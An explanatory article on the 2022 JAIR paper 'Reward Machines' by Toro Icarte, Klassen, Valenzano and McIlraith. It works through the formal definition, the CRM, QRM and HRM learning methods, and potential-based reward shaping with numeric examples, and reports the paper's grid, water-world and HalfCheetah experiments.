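# Reward Machines: the 2022 article by Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith

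## What a reward machine is

A reward machine is a finite state machine that defines the reward function of a reinforcement learning agent. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number as a reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and a person usually writes it. In a reward machine, this rule is a small diagram of states and arrows. Each state records how far the task has progressed, and the agent has access to the diagram.

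Researchers normally assume that the agent starts out knowing neither how its environment responds to its actions nor what earns reward. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) accept the first assumption but question the second. Somebody has to program the reward function, even for a robot that moves about in a real building. Yet the agent usually gets this program as a black box. It can query the reward for its current situation, but it cannot see that the programmer thought of the task as "get the coffee, then go to the office". It then needs a lot of experience to rediscover what the programmer had already written down. An agent with access to the code might use that structure to learn faster.

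The argument applies only when the reward is written as code that can be shown to the agent. Some agents instead learn their reward from expert demonstrations, from a person's approval and disapproval during training, or from a person's choices between pairs of recorded attempts. None of these sources spells out the stages of the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues claim only that most applications have a programmed reward. For the rest, they suggest as future work that a person could define the states and the transitions between them, and an algorithm could infer from demonstrations what to reward in each state.

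Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith released the article as a preprint in 2020, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) published it in 2022. Toro Icarte did the work as McIlraith's doctoral student in Toronto. His dissertation, also called *Reward Machines*, received an honourable mention at a 2023 planning conference, according to the University of Toronto's *Two PhD alumni honoured with dissertation awards at ICAPS 2023*. By then he was an assistant professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile.

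The same four people introduced reward machines at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. Their paper, *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), defined the machine and presented one learning method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). The journal article gives a cleaner definition, adds two learning methods and includes a technique for automatic reward shaping that the group published in 2019. It also reports the first experiments with reward machines on continuous control, and it tests agents on single tasks. The 2018 experiments all involved several tasks at once, and some readers wrongly concluded that the method worked only in that setting. The article won the 2023 IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize, which goes to an outstanding paper from the journal's preceding five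 years. The prize committee credited this line of research with connecting AI planning, reinforcement learning and formal methods.

### Reinforcement learning in symbols

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩, where S is the set of environment states and A is the set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). The process is called "Markov" because p and r depend only on the latest step.

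A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected discounted return,

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the first step is worth 1, and the same reward on the fourth step is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. An agent that gets its only reward for finishing a task therefore does best to finish quickly.

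Many learning methods work through the Q-function. The value q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For an optimal policy these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

q\*(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max q\*(s′, a′) ]

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Taking the action with the highest q\* value in every state is an optimal policy. But the agent does not know p, so it cannot solve the equation for q\* directly.

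Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, estimates the values from experience instead. The agent keeps a table of estimates q̃(s, a), and after each step it moves one entry part of the way towards a target:

q̃(s, a) ← q̃(s, a) + α · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max q̃(s′, a′) − q̃(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values in the article's grid experiments, and suppose for simplicity that every estimate starts at zero. The first time some step earns a final reward of 1, its estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. On the next attempt along the same path, the step before it has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225. News of the reward travels backwards one step per attempt. This is one reason why agents learn slowly from a reward that comes only at the end of a long task. (The other is that they may hardly ever reach the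 end.)

While it learns, the agent must also try actions that look bad. A common method is to pick a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. Q-learning still works because its target uses the maximum estimated value over next actions, whatever the agent does next. It therefore estimates the value of the best policy even when the agent follows a worse one. Methods that can learn about one policy from steps taken under another are called off-policy. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair.

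A table is impractical when there are very many states. Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace it with a neural network trained on random batches of past steps stored in a replay buffer. The network has one output per action, so it cannot handle continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. The article uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) for those, in which another network proposes the action. Both methods are off-policy, but DQN, unlike learning with a table, is not guaranteed to converge.

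### The formal definition

The article's running example is an office laid out as a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time in the four cardinal directions. It picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee cell, delivers it by stepping on the office cell, and breaks a decoration if it steps on one. The grid also has mail to collect and four locations called A, B, C and D. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking any decoration.

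A reward machine needs a vocabulary of events for such a task. This is a set P of propositional symbols, statements that are each true or false at a given step. Here P contains coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C and D. Given P, the environment states S and the actions A, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states.
- u₀, a member of U, is the initial state.
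- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U. Designers can leave F empty for a task that never ends.
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the state-transition function. 2^P stands for all the subsets of P, so the function takes the current machine state and the set of events that are true now, and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ : U → [S × A × S → ℝ] is the state-reward function. It assigns to each machine state a whole reward function of the ordinary kind, one that turns a step (s, a, s′) into a number.

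The environment's states are described by grid positions or joint angles, with no symbol for coffee. A labelling function L : S × A × S → 2^P supplies such symbols by returning the set of events that are true at each step. In the office, it is a lookup from cells to symbols. On a robot, it would be a set of detectors, which the article assumes are always correct.

Suppose the machine is in state u and the agent's action a takes the environment from s to s′. The function δᵣ(u) gives the reward for the step (s, a, s′). The labelling function gives the events L(s, a, s′), and the machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The cycle repeats from s′ and u′ until the environment or the machine reaches a terminal state.

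Many tasks do not need a whole reward function in each state. In a simple reward machine δᵣ takes the machine state and the set of events, and returns a plain number. The coffee task fits this format, with two machine states and a terminal state t:

| Machine state | Events at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | decoration | t | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
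| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | decoration | t | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | t | 1 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |

Any simple machine can be converted to a full machine. The reward function in state u returns the number that the simple machine assigns to the events of the step. In the coffee task, δᵣ(u₀) becomes the function that returns 0 for every step, and δᵣ(u₁) becomes the function that returns 1 for a step into the office and 0 for any other. The reverse conversion is not always possible. In the article's experiments with a simulated running robot, the agent receives a small penalty at every step that grows with the square of the forces on its joints. The events in that task concern only the places the robot reaches, so a fixed number for each event could not express the penalty.

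In the 2018 definition, δᵣ took a pair of machine states and so attached a reward function to each transition. The 2022 version attaches one to each state, which in automata theory is the change from a Mealy machine to a Moore machine. The new version can express the same rewards, because a state's reward function can determine from the step which transition is about to happen. It also needs fewer functions, since a machine has fewer states than transitions. Simple reward machines still put their numbers on the transitions, because that format sometimes needs fewer states.

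The 2022 article also adds terminal states. The 2018 reward machine for the coffee task had four states. Two of them looped forever at zero reward, one for a successful delivery and one for a broken decoration.

Papers from 2026 still take their definition from these two works, mostly in the simple form. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, use the five-part tuple of 2022, with one reward function per machine state. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, call reward machines an established mechanism and consider only the simple kind. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, also use the simple form, with a number for each combination of machine state and events. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal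 Temporal Logics* (2026) uses the 2018 form.

Another variant assigns a numerical reward to each pair of machine states. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant, as does *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), in which a language model writes the machine from a description of the task. In the table above, two rows lead from u₁ to t, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, so a single number for the pair (u₁, t) cannot cover both. The variant therefore needs separate end states for success and failure, which both papers provide.

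### The same step with two rewards

Parac and colleagues reuse the office and give coordinates, which makes it possible to follow the coffee task cell by cell. Their grid is 12 cells wide and 9 high. There is coffee at (3, 6), and the office is at (4, 4). The agent starts at (4, 6), one cell to the right of the coffee. Here is a successful delivery, run through the two-state machine:

| Step | Move | Events | Machine state | Reward |
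|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, (4, 6) to (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right, (3, 6) to (4, 6) | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | down, (4, 6) to (4, 5) | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | down, (4, 5) to (4, 4) | office | u₁ → t | 1 |

Suppose the agent starts from the same cell but doesn't fetch the coffee first. It moves down to (4, 5) and again to (4, 4). The second move has the same starting cell, action and destination as step 4 in the table, and the labelling function returns the same event. But the machine is still in u₀, where reaching the office changes nothing, so the reward is 0 and the episode continues. If the agent then fetches the coffee and comes back, it delivers on its eighth step instead of its fourth, and at γ = 0.9 the return falls from about 0.73 to about 0.48. If it had stepped on a decoration at any point, the machine would have moved straight to t and the episode would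 have ended with no reward.

So the step from (4, 5) down to (4, 4) earns a reward of 1 in one history and 0 in another. No function r(s, a, s′) can return both, so the reward is non-Markovian with respect to the grid. An agent that sees only its position cannot tell the two histories apart. It also cannot represent the right policy, because at (4, 6) it should go down if it has coffee and left if it doesn't.

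The conflict disappears if the agent also observes the machine state. Moving down earns 1 at ((4, 5), u₁) and 0 at ((4, 5), u₀). Toro Icarte and colleagues generalize this with the cross-product of environment and machine, whose states are the pairs (s, u). Each step determines the machine's next state, so the probability of going from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a is p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the state that δᵤ prescribes for that step, and zero otherwise. The reward is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), and the agent earns nothing more after the machine reaches a terminal state. This cross-product is an ordinary Markov decision process, and every policy has the same expected discounted return in it as in the original environment with the machine attached.

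The reward machine thus gives the agent a small memory. Brindise and colleagues point out that people can also encode past events in the environment state by hand, but that the number of states then tends to grow very large. In the office example, the grid has 108 cells. Recording which of the eight kinds of event have happened so far would multiply that by 2⁸, giving 27,648 states, and would still leave out the order of events. The reward machine tracks only what matters for the reward, which is whether the agent has coffee. The agent therefore has to learn about only 216 pairs of cell and machine state in which the task is still under way.

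A generic memory does not easily replace a reward machine. Krug and Neider tested agents on visiting places in a fixed order in a modified office world. Plain Q-learning inevitably scored low because it used only the agent's position. A DQN agent that received the last 100 environment states also did badly on the continuous versions of the tasks, although Krug and Neider judged that window long enough to cover all the necessary steps. QRM, which is given the reward machine, reached the optimal score in the discrete version.

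Since the cross-product is an ordinary Markov decision process, any standard algorithm can run on it unchanged. With Q-learning, the table simply gains an index for the machine state:

q̃(s, u, a) ← q̃(s, u, a) + α · [ r + γ max q̃(s′, u′, a′) − q̃(s, u, a) ]

Toro Icarte and colleagues call this the cross-product baseline. It keeps any convergence guarantee the algorithm has, so tabular Q-learning eventually finds an optimal policy. The article compares its own methods, which are counterfactual experiences (CRM), a hierarchy of sub-policies (HRM) and reward shaping, with this baseline because the baseline uses the machine only to keep track of u. An agent that wanders into the office without coffee updates one entry, for u₀, and learns nothing about how to reach the office once it has coffee.

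## How an agent learns faster by reading the machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe three methods that make more use of the machine than the cross-product baseline does. CRM replays each step in every machine state. HRM learns a separate sub-policy for each transition of the machine. Automated reward shaping computes extra rewards from the machine before learning starts.

### Replaying each step in every machine state

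Suppose the agent's action a takes the environment from s to s′. The machine was in one particular state at the time. For any other machine state ū, the agent can still compute the reward it would have received and the state the machine would have moved to. CRM does this for all of them and gives the learning algorithm the whole set of experiences:

{ ⟨s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))⟩ : ū ∈ U }

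One experience in the set is real, and the rest are synthetic. Using the set in tabular Q-learning takes two extra lines of code, one to build it and one to loop over it. With DQN or DDPG, the agent adds the whole set to the replay buffer.

In this example, the agent has no coffee and steps from (4, 5) down into the office at (4, 4). All estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

| Experience | Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | Target | Estimate |
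|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | u₀ | 0 | u₀ | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | stays at 0 |
| Synthetic | u₁ | 1 | t | 1 | rises from 0 to 0.5 |

The baseline makes only the first of these updates, which changes nothing, while CRM makes both. The new value soon spreads to other estimates. If the agent later moves down from (4, 6) to (4, 5), still without coffee, the synthetic experience for u₁ raises the estimate for that move to 0.225, just as a real experience would. By the time the agent first steps on the coffee cell, it has already learned part of the route to the office. Under the baseline, every estimate would stay at zero until the agent delivered a coffee by luck.

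Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that tabular Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy, as the baseline does, even though it also trains on synthetic experiences, which never happened. Q-learning's convergence proof requires repeated visits to every state-action pair, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and next states sampled fairly from the true transition probabilities. The synthetic experiences meet this last condition because the machine state has no influence on how the environment moves. If a robot's wheels slip one time in ten, they do so at every stage of the task, so a move observed in u₀ is an equally good sample for u₁. The agent computes the reward and the next machine state directly from the reward machine.

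The argument fails if the machine state affects the environment. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) study such a case in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. In their simulated gene therapy, a patient's symptoms worsen with probability 0.75 at each step until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order. After that, the symptoms improve with probability 0.75. An automaton tracks the visits, so a step taken before the change doesn't reflect the dynamics in any automaton state after it. Corazza and colleagues therefore replay each step only in automaton states with the same dynamics. The coffee task would need the same restriction if the robot moved more slowly with a full cup and the environment state did not record whether it was carrying one.

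The theorem also says nothing about speed, since it promises an optimal policy only in the limit. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, prove finite-time bounds for a different algorithm, which estimates the environment's transition probabilities and plans with them. They measure regret, the reward that a learner loses over T steps compared with an agent that knows the environment from the start. With O environment states, A actions and Q machine states, a standard algorithm on the cross-product has a regret bound that grows as

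D · Q · O · √(A · T)

where D measures how long it takes to get from one cross-product state to another. Their algorithm uses the machine's structure and has a bound that grows as

D · √((Q² · E + O² · A) · T)

where E is the largest number of event sets that matter in any one machine state. When the environment is much larger than the machine, the second bound is smaller by a factor of about Q. This is roughly the saving one would hope for from CRM, since the agent no longer has to learn the environment's behaviour again for each stage. But the result covers tasks that never end and a learner that maximises average reward, so it is not a bound for CRM itself.

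Toro Icarte and his co-authors used only methods that do not model the environment, but they expected the same ideas to help methods that do. The evidence so far supports this. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) reports that its model-based learner, when given the reward machine, needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best published alternatives.

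CRM has two practical weaknesses. It makes one update per machine state at every step, so learning takes more computation when the machine is large. And it helps only if the agent happens to do what a later stage of the task requires while still working on an earlier one. If the office door opened only for people with coffee, no step taken without coffee could end in the office, so replaying those steps would never produce a reward.

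### QRM and hindsight experience replay

QRM, the method from 2018, rests on the same idea. It keeps a separate value function q̃ᵤ for each machine state and updates all of them after every step:

q̃ᵤ(s, a) ← q̃ᵤ(s, a) + α · [ δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + γ max q̃ᵤ′(s′, a′) − q̃ᵤ(s, a) ]

Here u′ is the machine state that would follow u. When values are stored in a table, QRM is equivalent to CRM. Splitting CRM's table q̃(s, u, a) by machine state gives QRM's value functions, with the same numbers and the same updates.

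The two methods differ once neural networks replace the table. QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as part of its input. Training on one stage therefore also changes CRM's estimates for the others, which can help or hurt. CRM is much easier to build, because the programmer only has to add the machine state to each stored experience. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test QRM on continuous control because they saw no clear way to combine it with DDPG. Neither method is guaranteed to converge with neural networks.

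Both methods can also share experience across tasks. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave an example with three office tasks whose machines have four, four and five states, which makes 13 value functions. If an agent on patrol happens to enter the office, it learns nothing useful for the patrol but improves its estimates for the two delivery tasks. When there are too many value functions, they suggested updating a random subset at each step. Krug and Neider reuse the multiple updates for their symbolic reward machines, which need no labelling function. They prove convergence under the same conditions as for Q-learning.

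Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, also learns from relabelled experience. It suits agents that receive a goal as part of their input. When the agent fails to reach its goal, the method stores the attempt a second time as if the place the agent reached had been the goal. If an agent heading for A ends up at the mail room, the second copy is a successful example of going to the mail room. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, points out that such relabelling does not in general preserve the original task's return. CRM keeps the task fixed and changes only the stage at which the step takes place, so every synthetic reward is one the task could give.

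The choice between reward machines and hindsight replay depends on the tasks. A reward machine can describe tasks that a goal state cannot, such as reaching a place while avoiding certain objects, or going back and forth between two points. But an agent trained with hindsight replay can generalise to goals it has never seen, and Toro Icarte and colleagues did not know how to do the same for unseen reward machines.

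### One sub-policy per transition

HRM uses the diagram to divide the task into smaller ones. It builds on the 1999 options framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh, in which an option is a sub-policy with a set of states where it may start and a rule for when it stops. HRM creates one option for each pair of machine states ⟨u, uₜ⟩ connected by an arrow. The option can start whenever the machine is in u, and its purpose is to move the machine to uₜ. It stops when the machine moves from u to any other state or when the environment reaches a terminal state.

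For the task of bringing both coffee and mail to the office, the machine has four non-terminal states and HRM creates nine options. Five lead from one state to another: coffee first, mail first, mail after coffee, coffee after mail, and finally the office. The other four keep the machine in its current state. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave these self-loops out of their experiments because no optimal policy in their domains needs them. They also drop options that lead to failure, such as breaking a decoration, which requires a separate terminal state for failure. In the two-state coffee machine, delivery and breakage both lead from u₁ to t, so a single option would cover both.

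Each option learns from its own reward function. It receives the machine's ordinary reward δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) plus an extra term:

- a bonus r⁺ if the step moves the machine from u to uₜ;
- a penalty r⁻ if the step moves the machine from u to some third state;
- nothing extra if the machine stays in u.

Self-loop options get no extra term. In the grid experiments, the bonus was 1 and the penalty was 0. All the options learn from every step through the same off-policy replay as in CRM, so each step requires one update per arrow in the diagram.

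A higher policy chooses the next option from those that start in the current machine state. It also sees the environment state, so it can learn to fetch the mail first when the mail is closer. It trains on the machine's real reward, without bonuses. If an option starts in s, runs for k steps and collects a discounted reward R along the way, the higher policy's estimate for that choice moves towards

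R + γᵏ max q̃(s′, u′, uₜ′)

where s′ and u′ are the states in which the option stopped, and the maximum is over the options available there.

The bonuses give the agent something to learn from early. The coffee option gets its first reward when the agent first reaches the coffee, long before any delivery. But each option learns only to finish its own stage quickly, which can make the whole task slower. Suppose there are two coffee cells, one 4 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and the other 6 steps from the agent and 4 from the office.

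| Coffee cell | Steps to coffee | Steps from there to office | Option's return for reaching coffee | Return for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer | 4 | 10 | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 | 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25 |
| Farther | 6 | 4 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 |

The coffee option learns to go to the nearer cell because its return stops accumulating when the machine leaves u₀. A larger bonus would not help, since it multiplies both returns by the same factor. The higher policy cannot correct the mistake either, because "get coffee" is the only useful option in u₀ and the higher policy cannot choose which cell it leads to. As a result, the agent learns to deliver the coffee in 14 steps, although it could be done in 10.

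CRM finds the shorter route because its target for the coffee step includes the value of what comes next. The remaining delivery is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 at the farther cell and only 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 at the nearer one. A designer could fix HRM in this case by giving the two coffee cells different event names that lead to different machine states, which would create two options, but the designer would need to know in advance that the choice matters.

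HRM is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, even when it stores its values in a table. Hierarchical methods share this problem because they limit the agent to combinations of sub-policies, which may exclude the best policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues presented QRM in 2018 as a way to divide a task without excluding the best policy.

### Extra rewards from the diagram

The third method changes the reward and keeps the learning algorithm the same. Extra rewards for partial progress can teach the agent the wrong behavior if the designer chooses them carelessly. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of an agent that must walk to a door at the end of a long corridor and earns a reward for each quarter it completes. The agent may learn to step back and forth across the first quarter mark forever.

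In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, and the agent receives

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential Φ. The designer still has to find one that speeds up learning.

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, proposed computing it from the reward machine. Their method treats the machine as a tiny decision process of its own, in which the agent can make any set of events happen at will. Value iteration then finds the best return from each machine state by repeating

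v(u) ← max over event sets σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

until nothing changes. This works only for simple reward machines, since the calculation never looks at the environment. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, all values start at 0. The first sweep sets v(u₁) to 1, the reward for delivery. The second sets v(u₀) to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the third changes nothing. The final values are v\*(u₀) = 0.9, v\*(u₁) = 1 and v\*(t) = 0.

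The potential is then Φ = −v\*, which is −0.9 in u₀, −1.0 in u₁ and 0 in t. The next table shows the total reward for each kind of step, and what it would be if Φ had the opposite sign.

| Step | Original reward | With Φ = −v\* | With Φ = +v\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in u₀ | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Pick up coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break a decoration in u₀ | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Wait in u₁ | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
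| Break a decoration in u₁ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | 2 | 0 |

"Wait" here means any step that leaves the machine state unchanged. The middle column looks wrong because the agent earns 0.9 for breaking a decoration and 0.09 for waiting, but nothing extra for fetching the coffee. This happens because every terminal state must have potential zero, so moving from a negative potential to any ending, good or bad, counts as a gain.

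Camacho and colleagues explain that an agent that breaks a decoration gets one payment and then nothing more, while an agent that avoids decorations can go on collecting. The exact sums are more reassuring than that. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

Σ γᵏ · [ γ Φ(uₖ₊₁) − Φ(uₖ) ] = γᵀ Φ(u_T) − Φ(u₀)

with k running from 0 to T − 1. Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. Every episode starts in u₀ with potential −0.9 and ends in t with potential 0, so the extra rewards always add up to 0.9. The four-step delivery from the office grid now pays 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 2. Discounted, this comes to 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 1.458 = 1.629, which is the original return of 0.729 plus 0.9. Breaking a decoration on the first step gives 0 + 0.9. Even an agent that wanders in u₀ forever collects 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9.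 The extra is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies cannot change. With the opposite sign, every policy loses 0.9 instead.

From u₀, the extra rewards still ahead of the agent are worth 0.9. Waiting one step reduces their value to 0.81, and the extra reward of 0.09 for waiting exactly offsets that loss.

The potential must be zero when an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but nothing subtracts the potential added by the last transition. If an episode could end with the machine still in u₀ at potential −0.9, the agent would lose part of its 0.9, and it would lose more the earlier the episode ended, so shaping would favour long episodes.

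Since both signs preserve the optimal policies, the choice between them matters only for the speed of learning. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes the comparison possible. He proved that a tabular Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose estimates start higher by Φ(s). The two also behave alike under any rule that depends only on the differences between action values, which includes the usual one with occasional random actions. Shaping in a table thus amounts to a choice of starting values:

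| Starting estimate | Potential | Equivalent start in u₀ | Equivalent start in u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −v\* | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| 0 | +v\* | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −v\* | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | +v\* | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The best possible returns are 0.9 from u₀ and 1 from u₁. Wiewiora notes that the search for a goal can take exponentially long if the value estimates start below the true values, but in deterministic environments it stays polynomial if they start above them. If the estimates start at 0, the minus sign is a poor choice, because the agent earns 0.09 for its first aimless step and that action then looks better than the ones it has not tried. Breaking a decoration looks better still.

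But Toro Icarte and colleagues started the values at 2 in their grid experiments. An aimless step then has a target of 0.09 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.89, which is below 2, so the agent moves on to untried actions. The minus sign lowers the starting values to 1.1 and 1.0, which are just high enough to encourage exploration and leave the agent less to unlearn. This is a more convincing reason for the minus sign than the article's, which is that waiting with coffee earns a reward of 0.1 and waiting without it only 0.09.

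In later work, Parac and colleagues also use the more intuitive orientation, giving higher potentials to machine states closer to the goal. Their event detectors make mistakes, so the agent has only a probability for each machine state. Parac and colleagues therefore average the states' potentials, weighted by those probabilities.

With either sign, the potential depends only on the machine state. Every step that leaves the machine in u₀ earns the same extra reward, whether the agent moves toward the coffee or away from it, so shaping doesn't guide the agent within a stage. The equivalence between shaping and starting values holds only when the values are stored in a table. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against assuming it for neural networks, and cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably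 improved deep reinforcement learning, although in theory the constant should make no difference.

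## What the experiments found

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM, HRM and reward shaping with the cross-product baseline in four simulated environments:

| Environment | Learning algorithm | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | Q-learning | 4 | 60 |
| Minecraft-like grid | Q-learning | 10 | 6 on each of 10 maps |
| Water world | Double DQN | 10 | 2 on each of 10 maps |
| HalfCheetah | DDPG | 2 | 20 per task |

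Double DQN is a version of DQN that chooses the next action with one network and estimates its value with another, because using a single network for both tends to overestimate that value. HalfCheetah needs DDPG because its actions are continuous.

The article measures performance by average reward per step. If the best policy finishes a task in 100 steps, a policy that takes 104 scores 100/104, or 0.96 of the optimum. Under discounted return, which the group used in 2018, the same policy would score 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 of the optimum with γ = 0.9 and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 with γ = 0.8. The new measure is easier to interpret, and it penalizes HRM less for the slightly longer routes it often learns.

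### Grid worlds

The four office tasks are delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling A, B, C and D, all without breaking a decoration. In the main experiment, one agent learned all four, switching to the next task after each episode. CRM quickly learned to solve every task optimally and far outperformed the baseline. HRM learned even faster at first but settled on worse policies than CRM.

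When the agent had to learn only the hardest task, delivering both coffee and mail, CRM still did best, but its lead over the baseline was smaller. This makes sense because, with four tasks, CRM uses each step to train the machine states of all four.

In the second grid, which Andreas, Klein and Levine introduced in 2017, the agent collects raw materials and makes objects. To make a bridge, it must get iron and wood and then use a factory. The original task descriptions fixed the order of the subgoals, but the reward machines let the agent get the iron and wood in either order. The longest task has five subgoals, so an agent rarely finds the reward by chance. The methods ranked in much the same order as in the office grid, but the gap between them was far wider, and Toro Icarte and colleagues called Q-learning alone hopeless.

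Shaping helped both CRM and the baseline in the grids, but it made HRM worse in the office and did not help HRM in the Minecraft-like grid. The researchers were not certain why, though they found that HRM could do slightly better with shaping for some choices of bonus and starting values.

The coffee task suggests a possible reason, if the options learn from the shaped reward. The extra rewards add up to the same total for every policy only if the potential is zero at the end. But the coffee option ends when the machine enters u₁, where the potential is −1. These are the option's returns with a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9:

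| Behaviour | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coffee on step k | 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ |
| Wander forever | 0 | 0.9 |
| Break a decoration on step 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Shaping cuts the advantage of fetching the coffee to a tenth of its original size. A larger bonus would restore that advantage, which fits the finding that the choice of bonus matters.

### Water world

In the water world, balls of six colours bounce around a box, and the agent is another ball that can accelerate in four directions. A simple task is to touch a red ball and then a green one. Harder tasks combine several such pairs, which the agent can complete in any order, or end in failure if the agent touches a ball out of turn.

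CRM did best when the agent learned all ten tasks, and it also found better policies when the agent learned only one. HRM again learned faster at first but ended with lower scores. Shaping made every method perform worse in the ten-task experiment. The researchers scaled these scores to the best single run, so a score of 1 doesn't mean an optimal policy.

Part of CRM's lead over the baseline could come from extra training rather than from the synthetic experiences themselves. At each step, the baseline trained on 32 stored experiences, while CRM trained on 32 for every machine state. A baseline with equally large batches would have settled this, but the article does not include one.

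CRM and QRM performed about equally well in the water world, but CRM needed a larger network to do so. It used three layers of 1,024 units, while each QRM network had six layers of 64. However, QRM needs a separate network for every machine state. The task "red then green" has two non-terminal states, a task with three such pairs in any order has 26, and the ten tasks together have 77. Seventy-seven of QRM's networks would have about 1.6 million weights between their hidden layers, not much fewer than the 2.1 million in CRM's single network.

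### Two tasks for a running robot

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-dimensional robot with six joints. At each step, the agent chooses how much force to apply to each joint. Toro Icarte and colleagues set two tasks for the robot, and a different method performed best on each.

In the first task, the robot runs back and forth between points A and B as many times as it can in 1,000 steps. Each lap earns a reward of 1,000, with a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, CRM completed about nine laps per episode and HRM about six. DDPG on the cross-product was still no better than a random policy after 30 million training steps, which took over three days.

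HRM lost time at the turns because its options learned to reach the next point as fast as possible. The robot arrived at full speed and ran on for several steps before it could stop. CRM's value estimates include rewards received after the turn, so the robot learned to slow down before reaching the point.

In the second task, the robot runs past B, C, D and E to reach F, and earns a reward of 1,000 only at F. The reward machine is a chain of six states. The researchers designed this task to suit HRM and to be difficult for CRM. HRM reached F in fewer than 90 steps. CRM reached it in 120 steps in some runs, but performed unreliably.

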